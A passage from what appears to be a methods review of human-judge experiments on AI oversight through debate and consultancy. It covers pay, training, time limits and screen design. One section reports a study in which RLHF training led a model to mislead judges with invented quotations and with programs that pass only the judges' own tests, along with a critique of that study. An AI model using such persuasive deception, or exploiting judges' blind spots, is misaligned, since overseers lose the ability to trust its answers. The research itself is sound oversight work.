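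Pay could also change who applies to oversight studies. Suppose able judges are right 80 per cent of the time and others 60 per cent, and able judges make up half the applicants at a high rate of pay but a quarter at a low one. Cutting the rate lowers average accuracy from 70 to 65 per cent, even though nobody tries less hard. Someone comparing two published studies could easily mistake this for an effect of pay on effort. Who takes part can also differ between conditions in studies that compare judging with and without AI help, since people who rely on AI at work may refuse the unaided condition or leave when assigned to it.

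Higher pay can also attract the wrong people. Sehgal and colleagues found that chatbot use on Prolific was more common in better-paid tasks, and a bonus for right answers gives participants more reason to paste a debate into a chatbot.

### What would settle whether bonuses matter

To separate a bonus's effect on effort from its effect on who signs up, researchers would have to advertise the same fee to everyone and reveal the bonus only after people had accepted the task and passed the comprehension check. They could then randomly assign judges to receive no bonus, 50 cents for a correct verdict or a sum as large as the fee. If even the largest bonus changed nothing, it would be hard to argue that the amount was too small.

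The same experiment should include both debate and consultancy. If a bonus raises accuracy by five points under each method, the difference between them stays the same, and researchers comparing methods could omit the bonus. If it helps only with debate, perhaps because debates take more effort to follow, studies that paid a flat fee have underestimated debate's advantage. Detecting a five-point rise from 60 per cent would take about 1,500 judges for each level of bonus, with one verdict each. Testing whether the rise differs between the two methods would take several times more.

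Reading times would help explain a null result. If judges offered the large bonus read longer but were no more accurate, they lacked evidence or ability rather than effort. If they did not read longer, they may already have been doing their best, or may have doubted that more reading would help.

Confidence reports need a separate test with three groups of judges. The first two would be paid by the quadratic rule, but only the first would see the formula and some worked examples. The second would be told just that honest reports earn the most on average. The third would receive a flat fee and a request to be honest. If judges in the first group had the misunderstanding that Khan and colleagues found, their reports would cluster at the maximum. If the third group were as well calibrated as the others, researchers could drop the formula and spend the money on more judges.

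## Training, practice and learning over time

Researchers can also spend money on making each judge better. Some teams give judges one practice debate and then ask for a single verdict, while others keep the same people judging for months. Judges may improve during a long study, and researchers have to avoid mistaking that improvement for an effect of the oversight method.

### Seven months of judging at New York University

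Michael and colleagues had 19 people serve as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debating team, each with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. After pilots in autumn 2022, the researchers collected data from February to August 2023.

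The questions came from the collection of science fiction stories that Parrish and colleagues had used. The team chose questions that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story, and that everyone got right with unlimited time. Debaters wrote speeches of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and judges saw only the quoted parts of the story. Each person judged at most one question about any story, so that nobody already knew the plot.

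Judges gave 413 verdicts, or about 22 each. GPT-4 acted as debater or adviser in some sessions, and people did in the others. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between judges' stated confidence and their accuracy, with verdicts grouped into ten-point confidence bands.

| | Sessions | Judge right (%) | Average rounds | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
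| Human consultancy | 96 | 74 | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78 | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80 | 4.2 | 0.17 |

With human advisers, debate beat consultancy by ten points (p = .04), and the result barely stayed significant (p = .049) when the team allowed for differences between judges. With GPT-4 as the adviser, there was no detectable difference. Judges in human consultancies tended to be overconfident. Judges in human debates tended to be underconfident when they claimed less than 90 per cent confidence, but those who claimed at least 95 per cent were right only 88 per cent of the time.

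### What those judges learned

Michael and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every session and had them fill in a form about what had gone wrong or right. Once everyone had finished with a story, the group met to discuss the mistakes. The researchers gave this feedback because they wanted both sides to perform as well as people can, and they could collect only a limited number of debates.

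Some lessons applied to judging in general. Judges usually came to vote against any debater they caught in an obvious lie, although the team had not told them to punish lies heavily. Other lessons applied only to GPT-4. Participants advised one another to ask it for a summary of the whole story, because it might reveal the right answer while defending the wrong one. Judges were right in 87 per cent of the consultancies in which GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, and in 74 per cent of those in which it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40 per cent of the time. Learning to catch GPT-4's lies may therefore not prepare judges for a more skilled deceiver.

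It is unknown whether the judges became more accurate over the seven months. The team's statistical model has terms for the condition and the judge, but not for time. Comparing the earlier and later halves of the 154 human debates would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement only if accuracy rose by about 16 points or more.

The judges differed in ability, though by less than the rankings suggest. The two best were right in all 36 human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90 per cent of the time. Some of those scores reflect luck, since the average judge saw only about eight human debates. The model's estimated accuracy is about 90 per cent for a judge one standard deviation above the average and about 79 per cent for a judge one standard deviation below it.

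Practice also complicates the comparison between debate and consultancy, because the team introduced consultancy only in June and AI debaters in July. Suppose judges gained one point of accuracy a month in any format, and the average consultancy took place three months after the average debate. Practice would then have raised accuracy in consultancy by three points relative to debate, and debate's true advantage would be 13 points instead of ten. But if skill at judging debates doesn't carry over to consultancy, the judges had more relevant practice for debate, and some of the ten points came from that practice. The consultants were learning too, since the group's feedback sessions included tips for dishonest consultants, such as claiming that the story contained no evidence for the other answer.

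More of the same training might not have raised accuracy much. A slide deck on the study, NYU's *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), describes it as a "fairly intensive many-month effort" and suggests that there may be few easy gains left on these questions. The team estimates that even a perfectly informed judge would agree with the official answers only about 92.5 per cent of the time, as some of the questions are disputable. Judges got about 24 human debates wrong. In 11 of them the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which training judges could not fix. In nine the judge had overlooked a clear argument, which training might fix. (The same debate can fall into both groups.)

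### Thirty recruits, 21 judges

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and trained the judges before the main experiment. They recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a company that finds workers by referral and had vetted them for general reasoning ability.

In the first week, each person judged 24 easy questions about articles from the magazine *Slate* and saw the right answer after each one. The questions were split evenly among four procedures. In static debate and static consultancy, judges read a finished transcript, while in the interactive versions they could comment or ask questions after each round.

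In the second week, the workers judged 24 hard questions about science fiction stories and never learned whether they were right. The team then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the group and everyone whose written explanations it had rated low, which left 21 people. Finally, the judges spent one to two hours on an online calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

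Before the main test, the team spent five more weeks running seven smaller experiments to improve the debaters and the procedures. These produced 2,362 judgments, or about 112 from each of the 21 judges. Including the first two weeks, a typical judge had judged about 160 questions before the main test began. The main test gave each judge 47 new questions over four weeks and produced 953 judgments.

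Judges were wrong in 12 per cent of debates and 22 per cent of consultancies. Debate's advantage was clear in the static versions (p = .001) and only just significant in the interactive ones (p = .048). Being able to question the debaters did not make judges more accurate. Judges were better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, and in debates they tended to be underconfident. In static debates, judges gave 65 per cent of their verdicts with at least 75 per cent confidence, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right.

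The judges decided 86 to 92 per cent of static debates correctly in each of the earlier experiments and the main test. They were already accurate in the first experiment, after 48 practice questions, and improved little or not at all over the next hundred or so questions. However, the questions and the debaters changed between experiments, so harder questions could have hidden some improvement. The judges also had little room to improve, since people who can read the whole story without a time limit get about 89 per cent of the hard questions right.

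### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Khan and colleagues withheld the answers to the hard questions from judges because overseers won't have such answers either. Researchers can check answers to easy questions and use them for training, but on the questions where oversight matters most, nobody will be able to tell a trainee whether a verdict was right. A study that trains judges with answers to hard questions therefore measures how well they do with help that real overseers won't have.

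Judges who are shown the correct answers also learn about the test itself. A judge who sees the answers to dozens of questions from one collection may learn how its writers construct tempting wrong answers, or which phrases a particular model uses when it is bluffing. Scores would then rise even if the judge got no better at judging arguments. Michael and colleagues told judges to pick the answer the question's writer had marked as correct and explained how the writers had worked, so knowing the writers' habits was a legitimate part of the task. That makes it harder to say how the same judges would do on questions from another source.

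Hiding the answers does not fully remove this problem. When Khan's team showed judges only a question and its two possible answers, with no debate, the judges were right 60 per cent of the time about stories they hadn't read. The team ran this test after the main experiment had begun, when the judges had already seen many such questions. The judges may have picked up some of the writers' habits, or the right answers may have sounded more plausible.

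The team selected its judges without using the hard answers for a similar reason. If it had kept the people with the highest scores, it would have chosen them by a standard unavailable in real oversight. Agreement with the group is a reasonable substitute only when the group is usually right. Suppose a judge is right on a share p of the questions, the majority is right on a share m, and their mistakes are unrelated. The judge agrees with the majority on a share

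pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)

of the questions. If the majority is right 95 per cent of the time, a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time agrees with it on 86 per cent of questions, and one who is right 70 per cent of the time on 68 per cent. Agreement then ranks them correctly. If the majority is right half the time, both agree with it on half the questions, and the test tells researchers nothing. If the majority is right only 40 per cent of the time, the better judge agrees less often (42 against 46 per cent), so the team would drop the wrong person.

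After selecting the judges, Khan and colleagues checked the hidden answers and found that ranking the workers by accuracy would have given nearly the same order. Their method worked on these questions, where most judges were usually right, but it could fail on questions that exploit a widespread mistake. A deceptive AI system would have the most reason to look for those questions.

### Separating practice from the method

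Judges who give dozens of verdicts may get better, get tired or change how much they trust the debaters. Suppose practice adds 0.2 percentage points of accuracy with each question, and everyone judges 24 consultancies followed by 24 debates. The average debate comes 24 questions later than the average consultancy, so judges would be nearly five points more accurate on debates even if the two methods were equally good.

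Khan and colleagues avoided this bias with a Latin square, a grid in which every condition appears once in each row and column. The simplified version below divides 48 questions into four sets and the judges into four groups.

| | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Static debate | Static consultancy | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy |
| Group 2 | Static consultancy | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy | Static debate |
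| Group 3 | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy | Static debate | Static consultancy |
| Group 4 | Interactive consultancy | Static debate | Static consultancy | Interactive debate |

Each judge uses all four procedures and sees each question only once, but across judges every question is assessed under all four. A strong judge or an easy question therefore raises every procedure's average equally. Rotation alone does not control for practice, because if everyone answered the sets in order from A to D, judges in the first group would always start with static debate. The team therefore shuffled the questions separately for each judge, so that on average each procedure had an equal share of early and late verdicts.

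A judge's chance of being right might be modeled as the sum of the judge's ability, the question's easiness, the procedure's effect, and the practice gained from earlier questions. When two procedures are compared, the rotation cancels the ability and easiness terms and the shuffling cancels the practice term on average, leaving the difference between the procedures' effects.

Rotating the order of procedures does not cancel practice effects if practice helps with one procedure more than another. Someone who has watched debaters expose each other's selective quotations may start asking a lone consultant for the missing lines, which would shrink debate's advantage. Researchers can check by comparing debate with consultancy in each judge's early verdicts and again in the late ones. If debate's advantage changes, the overall average may not apply to either beginners or experienced judges.

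Judges can also learn about the study's design. If a team gave every judge exactly as many honest consultants as dishonest ones, a judge who had agreed with the first several would have reason to distrust the rest. Khan's team therefore decided at random, for each consultancy, which answer the consultant would defend. Some judges had more dishonest consultants than others, so the team calculated accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two.

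### Studies with one practice round

Liu and colleagues gave participants a comprehension check and one practice debate with feedback. That is enough to show people the task and remove anyone who misunderstood it, but one debate can't teach much about spotting a misleading argument. Each person then gave only one verdict, so practice could not favour one condition over another, and the team did not need rotation or shuffling.

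Debate may help people judge more accurately even if they have never judged one before. In the study by Carro and colleagues, whose judges also gave one verdict each, debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = .028), while accuracy under consultancy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker than it looks, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. The percentages imply 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. With so few judges, chance could easily produce the nine-point difference between the final scores.

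Trained judges scored much higher, at 84 to 88 per cent in debates, but those figures are not comparable with the 57.6 per cent. The trained judges had quotations they knew to be genuine, whereas Carro's debaters argued without such a source. Some of Carro's judges also began with a false belief, while most judges at New York University began with no opinion.

### How much of the success was due to training

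Parrish and colleagues found null results with judges who had less practice than those in the two later studies, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Hired writers | Hired writers | Mostly student debaters | Language models |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds to search it | Five minutes to search it | Debaters' quotations only | Debaters' quotations only |
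| Length | Opening arguments | Arguments and one rebuttal | Until the judge stopped | Three rounds |
| Preparation of judges | Reading test | Pilot round | Feedback after every session | About 160 earlier judgments, 24 with answers |
| Debate compared with | Reading without arguments | Reading without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy |
| Difference in accuracy | None detected | None detected | 10 points | 10 points |

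Debate is more likely to come out ahead in the comparisons in the last two columns. Parrish's judges could search the story themselves, so debate had to help them beyond what they learned from their own reading. The judges in the later studies could not search the story, and debate was compared with an adviser who lied half the time. The results might have been much the same even if all four studies had used the same judges.

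Michael and colleagues explain the difference without mentioning training. They say their debates could always go on for another round, so a debater who lied risked exposure. Their judges could question the debaters, and had to rely on them because they couldn't search the story. Khan's team found that static debates worked as well as interactive ones, which is evidence against questioning being the main reason. Limiting judges to quotations is a more likely reason, because both successful studies did it.

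Studies that keep the same judges give better evidence about training. In the New York study, the same people judged both human and AI debaters, and debate beat consultancy only when the debaters were human. In January 2024, Khan's team gave its experienced judges debates between weaker models. The judges were less accurate than in any of the earlier experiments with GPT-4, so practised judges evidently still depend on good debaters.

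One comparison suggests that training judges may reduce debate's advantage over consultancy. Khan's first experiment used an early version of GPT-4 like the one in the New York study, without the later improvements to its arguments. Debate beat consultancy in Khan's experiment but not in New York. Feedback may explain part of the difference. The New York judges learned after each session whether GPT-4 had been lying, which could have taught them how to catch it. That would have raised their accuracy in consultancy and left debate with less to add. Khan's judges received no such feedback after their first week. But the two teams also used different prompts and questions, so this is only a possibility.

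Training may have raised accuracy overall, and it probably helped judges follow the rules and use the confidence scale. These studies can't show that it was responsible for debate's advantage over consultancy, because everyone in each study had roughly the same preparation and there was no untrained group for comparison.

### Assigning training at random

To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign some judges to receive it and others not to. None of the studies above did so, and such a trial may not exist. Recchia and colleagues came closer than most when they gave some participants material to help them question an AI system, such as a pair of opposing arguments or a list of things to look up. The material helped participants with the question at hand, but they did not practise a skill that they would later use without it.

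A trial could use four groups. Half the judges would work through 24 easy questions with answers, as Khan's judges did in their first week. The other half would spend the same time, for the same pay, on reading tasks without debates or advisers, so that any difference would come from practice at judging rather than extra hours or goodwill. Researchers would then randomly assign half of each group to debate and half to consultancy, and test everyone on hard questions without showing them the answers.

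If training raised accuracy equally under both methods, studies of beginners would underestimate how well overseers can do but would still identify the better method. If training helped only with debate, the null results might partly reflect poor preparation, and Irving and Askell's idea of a threshold of ability would gain support. If it helped more with consultancy, because practice teaches people how to question a single adviser, debate's lead among beginners would overstate its value to a developer with professional overseers. Training might also raise scores on other easy questions but not on hard ones. In that case, developers could not rely on practice with checkable questions to prepare overseers for questions whose answers developers cannot check.

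Such a trial is affordable. About 40 people in each of the four groups would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that training widens debate's lead by ten points. This assumes that each judge gives 20 verdicts, that about 80 per cent of them are right, and that judges differ in ability as much as those in New York. Khan's judges took at least nine minutes per judgment on average and earned $35 an hour, so 160 people answering 44 questions each would cost around $40,000. A third half-sized group that saw no answers during practice would show whether any improvement comes from feedback or familiarity.

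Researchers running a trial of training would have to keep weak trainees in the analysis. Khan's team dismissed nine of its 30 recruits, which is reasonable for an employer who wants good judges. In a trial, dismissing the worst trainees while keeping everyone in the untrained group would make training look effective even if nobody had learned anything.

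## Time limits

Judges need time to apply their training, so researchers also have to decide how long each judgment may take. A short limit can make a task too hard to check without help, which leaves room for an oversight method to make a difference. A longer limit keeps any one judgment from costing too much. Researchers also use a minimum time or a rule about reading speed to catch people who do not read.

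### Forty-five seconds with a story

Many oversight experiments use questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish et al., 2021), a multiple-choice dataset about long texts, mostly science fiction. *QuALITY* used a time limit to identify hard questions. Workers could study a question and its four possible answers for as long as they liked before revealing the text. They then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer after it disappeared. Five workers tried each question this way, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Other workers read the whole text without a time limit, and their majority vote helped determine the correct answer.

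Readers under a time limit answered correctly 48.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Half of the 6,737 questions were classed as hard because most of these readers missed them. The majority vote of readers without a time limit was right on about nine in ten questions, even among the hard ones.

The "hard" label also depends on how skilled the timed readers are. Their accuracy rose from 39.5 per cent in the first round to 58.4 per cent in the last, probably because they found better ways to search. If all questions were equally difficult, five readers with first-round accuracy would label 69 per cent of them hard, and five with last-round accuracy would label 35 per cent hard. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true shift was probably smaller, but some early questions may be labelled hard only because the readers were new to the task.

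Later teams therefore added conditions for including questions. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if fewer than half of the fast readers got it right and all of the unhurried readers got it right and considered it unambiguous. They also used only one question per story, which left 200 questions for all their experiments with human judges. Michael and colleagues dropped questions that readers could answer from a sentence or two of the story.

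Fast readers' mistakes are an imperfect guide to what will fool a judge with a little more time. In their single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues chose the wrong answer for each question either because fast readers had fallen for it or because careful readers had named it the most tempting. Judges who had 90 seconds with the story and no other help were right 70.2 per cent of the time when the choice was based only on fast readers' mistakes, and 62.5 per cent when it was based only on careful readers' judgements. The team had no convincing explanation. Some of the fast readers may have been guessing, in which case their mistakes wouldn't show that an answer was tempting.

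### Longer limits and how judges use them

Parrish and colleagues based the time limit in their two-turn study on how long the 16 best judges in the pilot needed. These judges took a median of 73 seconds to decide after the opening arguments and 117 seconds once they could see the story. The 75th percentiles were 101 and 195 seconds, which the team added to get a limit of about five minutes per judgment. Such a cap controls cost and rarely makes anyone hurry, but a limit based only on the best judges may be too low for the rest. Worledge and colleagues capped each court case at ten minutes for similar reasons.

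A penalty for each extra round can replace a time limit. The New York debaters could reveal up to 1.8 per cent of the story per round, so without a limit they could have quoted all of it in about 55 rounds. That would have closed the gap in knowledge between debaters and judges, which the experiment was designed to study. Michael's team penalised each extra round, which made judges stop long before round 55, and sometimes too early.

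Parrish's group also tried different limits while its writers were still producing arguments for the single-turn study. The first round's limit was 60 seconds, but several judges said they couldn't read the arguments in that time, so in the second round half of the questions had a 90-second limit. In the third round, half had 90 seconds and half had 120. Parrish and colleagues report virtually no difference in accuracy, and if anything slightly lower accuracy at 120 seconds than at 90. The little gain from longer limits was mainly among judges who had the story without quotations or arguments.

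The pilot is weak evidence that time doesn't matter. The limits rose from round to round while the judges gained practice and the writers learned from feedback, so either change could have hidden an effect of time or been mistaken for one. The range was also narrow, since even in two minutes a judge can read only a small part of a 5,000-word story.

Judges in the main experiment did not use all their time. The median judge took 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with quotations added and 57 with quotations and arguments. Reading two full-length arguments, about 170 words, would take 25 seconds even at a fast 400 words a minute, but judges who had the arguments took only three seconds longer than those who had only the story and quotations. They must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story. A longer limit would not have helped judges who were already stopping early.

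### Judges with three or ten minutes against a trained model

The best-known study of judges working under a time limit is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. The study used two small models, each with seven billion parameters. One chose between two answers to questions from Pang's collection and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

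The team trained two versions of the first model, one with a general reward model and one with a task-specific reward model. They fitted the general one to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies, and the task-specific one to verdicts from Khan's judges. There were too few human verdicts on programs to fit a task-specific reward model for the second model, so the team rewarded it when a program passed its two easiest tests. In a pilot, programmers had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

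Thirty-five freelancers judged the story questions, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Ten trainees in each group had already been dropped, some for agreeing blindly with the model and others for submitting work that appeared to come from ChatGPT. Story judges had three minutes per question and could read the full text. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on test cases they wrote. The judges assessed answers to 250 questions for each task without knowing whether a trained or an untrained model had written them, and no judge saw a question twice.

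The table compares verdicts on the models' answers before and after training.

| | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Story questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, puts the share of right answers under the general reward at about 52 per cent before training and 50 per cent after it. The abstract of the original paper reports that the rate of wrongly accepted answers increased "by 24.1%" on stories and "18.3%" on programs. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases are about 60 per cent.

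The task-specific figures also imply that judges rejected more correct answers. Approval rose by 6.0 points and wrong verdicts by 15.6. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, wrongly accepted answers rose by about 11 points as a share of all answers, and rightly accepted ones fell by about five. Judges were then wrong more than half the time, but Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, so some of these judges may have been undecided.

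Error rates rose for 71 and 76 per cent of the story judges under the two rewards and for nine of the ten programmers, though the programming result is only just significant (p = .049). Less time spent judging does not explain the rise, since story judges used the full three minutes for both versions of the model and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

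The trained model's invented quotations and statistics were more convincing than the untrained model's, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. Its programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on tests. One program passed all four tests the judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones.

The programmers' stated confidence means little because of how they were paid. A fully confident verdict earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while "unsure" earned $2, so someone who was only guessing would average $5 by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues warn against reading stated confidence as a probability.

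### What the critique found

Chandna and colleagues examined the code and concluded that much of the effect may come from faults in the training rather than from human feedback itself. During training, the code cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), although they average more than 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, 86 to 88 per cent lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given no part of the story. The model answering the questions therefore had little chance of finding the right answer and no reward for doing so, so it could only learn to persuade. When they repeated the original training, that model gave the same letter in about 98 per cent of its answers.

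Chandna and colleagues then retrained under the general reward with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. Accuracy stayed near chance with the newer model when the stories were still cut short, so the missing text explains much of the difference. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also found that the code had cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain that model.

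Wen told the critics that Khan's judges had not seen the stories either. But those judges could use verified quotations and, in debates, an opponent's objections, while the reward model had only one side's argument.

The critique does not change the finding that judges who could read the full story accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model trained to sound convincing. But the study no longer gives good evidence that ordinary training on human feedback would produce such a model.

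### Minimum times and reading speeds

Most adults read ordinary prose at 200 to 300 words a minute. A judge who finishes a 700-word debate in 70 seconds, or 600 words a minute, has almost certainly skimmed it. Liu and colleagues set their countdowns at 600 words a minute. Their later cut-off of 400 words a minute equals 105 seconds for the same debate.

The rule is more informative because the two speeds differ. Someone who would have clicked through immediately has to wait 70 seconds, but will still fall short of the 105 seconds the rule requires. If the countdown had also been set at 400 words a minute, nobody could have failed the rule, and the team could not have distinguished people who read the text from people who only waited.

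Reading time is still a crude sign of effort, since a judge can pass a time check while looking at their phone. Among Parrish's MTurk workers, those who took longer on average were no more accurate. Under a very short limit, even conscientious workers will get many questions wrong, so you can't tell from accuracy alone who isn't trying. Pang's team therefore made one question in ten a catch trial that anyone could answer in time. Workers got 83.8 per cent of these right, so most were making an effort.

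Excluding fast readers can also bias a comparison if the rule applies to the main task. For example, Liu's team tested extra length as one of its manipulative styles. If wordy speeches make people skim, a speed rule removes more judges from that condition than from the others, and those who remain are unusually patient. Researchers can avoid this by applying the rule to a practice debate that everyone reads before random assignment. Otherwise, they should report results with and without the fast readers.

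### Whether the results would survive more time

The main objection to a short time limit is that its results may disappear when judges have longer. This is almost certain for the story questions. The researchers define the right answer as the one unhurried readers choose, so a judge with time to read the story will usually find it. Wen's story judges ran out of time, and three minutes is enough to read perhaps a fifth of a story. With half an hour each, they would probably have rejected most of the wrong answers.

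The programming result depends less on the time limit. The programmers used nearly all of their ten minutes, but the trained model's programs passed the kind of test the programmers tended to write. More time would help them only if they used it to write better tests, not more of the same kind.

Researchers defend time limits by arguing that real overseers are short of time too. Wen and colleagues point out that much human feedback comes from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each comparison, and the Los Angeles court's attorneys have about four minutes a case. But the OpenAI contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study took a median of about 50 minutes to review an example, five times as long as Wen's programmers had. The argument therefore supports a time limit only to the extent that the limit matches the time available in a particular job.

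Researchers also use short time limits to make questions hard, as a substitute for a lack of ability. But lack of time and lack of ability may lead to different mistakes. A person who has read a fifth of a story knows that they haven't checked the rest, and may be appropriately unsure. Someone who has studied an argument for an hour without understanding its flaw may feel confident. If so, experiments with short limits will make overseers look better calibrated than they would be when a system is more capable than they are.

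A time limit may also change which kind of help looks best. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared AI-assisted decisions made with and without time pressure. Under pressure, people overrelied on advice that came first more than on other kinds of assistance. The study did not find that difference when people weren't under pressure. Testing only hurried people would therefore have overstated the danger of showing the advice first.

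### Assigning the limit at random

To find out whether a method's advantage depends on the clock, researchers would randomly assign both the method and the time limit. Suppose accuracy after t minutes on a question with two possible answers is

0.5 + (c − 0.5)(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where c is the accuracy a judge would reach with unlimited time, and τ sets how slowly they get there. Debate could help by lowering τ, so that judges reach the same accuracy sooner, or by raising c, so that they can answer questions they would otherwise never get right. In the table, the first case has c at 95 per cent, with τ at 15 minutes alone and five with debate. In the second, τ is five minutes and debate raises c from 70 to 85 per cent.

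| Time limit | Debate saves time: alone | Debate saves time: with debate | Debate raises the ceiling: alone | Debate raises the ceiling: with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 58% | 70% | 59% | 66% |
| 10 minutes | 72% | 89% | 67% | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 94% | 95% | 70% | 85% |

Debate might only save people time, or it might raise the ceiling on what they can answer. It helps at three or ten minutes in both cases, so researchers could not distinguish them with one short limit. At an hour, the advantage has vanished if debate only saves time, but is larger than at the shorter limits if debate raises the ceiling. A developer could value a method that only saves time by the minutes it saves. Only a method that raises the ceiling would help with questions that people can't answer however long they take.

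The test would compare limits of ten and 60 minutes, with judges working either alone or with debate. If debate's advantage shrinks as it does in the first case, a study of about 500 people giving one verdict each would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. The judging would take at most about 290 hours, which would cost a little over $5,000 at the rate Liu's team paid. Asking the same judges for a provisional verdict after ten minutes would be cheaper, but people who know they have an hour read differently from people who have ten minutes.

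## What the overseer sees on the screen

How judges spend their time depends partly on what researchers show them. Two teams may both report that participants had help from an AI system, though one team displayed a verdict with a percentage and the other displayed a list of web pages. People can accept a verdict without thinking, but they have to read the web pages to benefit from them. The screen is therefore part of the treatment, and a result from one screen may not hold for another. A few studies have kept the task the same and changed only what people saw.

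### Nine versions of one fact-checking assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Prolific participants to judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and their majority vote counted as the right answer.

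Participants started with a short tutorial that described the task, the one-hour session and the pay, and explained why checking AI output matters. They then took a reading quiz with immediate feedback and had to answer every question correctly before continuing. Those who would have an AI assistant also read that it was still learning and could make mistakes. For the rest of the hour, participants rated one sentence after another and could search the web. The instructions encouraged them to spend more time on fewer sentences.

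The assistant was a Gemini model that the team had trained to split a sentence into factual claims, search the web, select word-for-word quotations as evidence, explain whether the evidence supported each claim and then give a verdict on the whole sentence. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence score was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. This score was fairly well calibrated. The assistant's output appeared in a blue box above the sentence, with a warning that it could be misleading.

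On its own, the assistant was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for the average unaided participant. It was right about only 60.5 per cent of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, which left room for people to improve on its answers. The team compared ten screens on these sentences, one without help and nine with different parts of the assistant's output. About 72 people used each screen, and nobody used more than one.

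Only one of the nine versions significantly improved accuracy over no help. It showed the search results and the selected quotations, but not the assistant's reasoning, verdicts or confidence. Accuracy was 73.3 per cent with this version and 67.3 per cent without help (p = .023). Search results without the selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7 per cent).

Three versions of the screen made people significantly worse on the sentences the assistant got wrong: the full output, the output without the confidence score, and the verdict with only the confidence score. Showing the verdict alone did not have a significant effect. The table gives the percentage of correct ratings for two of the assisted screens and for people working without help. The 45 per cent is inferred from the published figures, and the last column is a calculation that assumes people would behave the same way if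 the assistant were right 87.7 per cent of the time.

| What people saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences | If the assistant were right 87.7% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 | 70 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 | 77 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 | 81 |

Showing participants the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 16 points, to below chance, when the assistant was wrong.

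The last column shows how easily a study could recommend the wrong screen. When the assistant is usually right, the version that leads people to accept the most wrong advice also gives the highest overall accuracy. On these figures, it gives higher accuracy than the quotations-only version once the assistant is right more than about 74 per cent of the time. The real threshold may differ, because people may use the assistant differently on easier sentences. But Jain and colleagues found that some other versions did better than quotations alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

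### The advantage that practice removed

The evidence for the quotations-only screen is weaker than the evidence against the verdict screens. With nine versions compared against the same baseline, a simple correction for multiple tests would raise the quotations-only p-value from .023 to about .2. The p-value for the harm from combining verdicts with reasoning was below .001 and would stay below .01 after the same correction.

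In a larger follow-up, 264 people used the quotations-only screen. The team took their majority vote on each low-confidence sentence and kept the assistant's verdicts on the rest. The combined verdicts were right on 91.3 per cent of the full set, compared with 89.3 per cent when unaided people supplied the votes. However, the unaided votes came from the first wave of the study, and everyone from the earlier waves could take part in the follow-up, so some of the two-point gain may come from practice. The team also chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences on which it measured the gain, which tends to inflate the result.

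By the third wave, unaided participants were right on 74.1 per cent of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing participants the full output with a confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0 per cent (p = .004).

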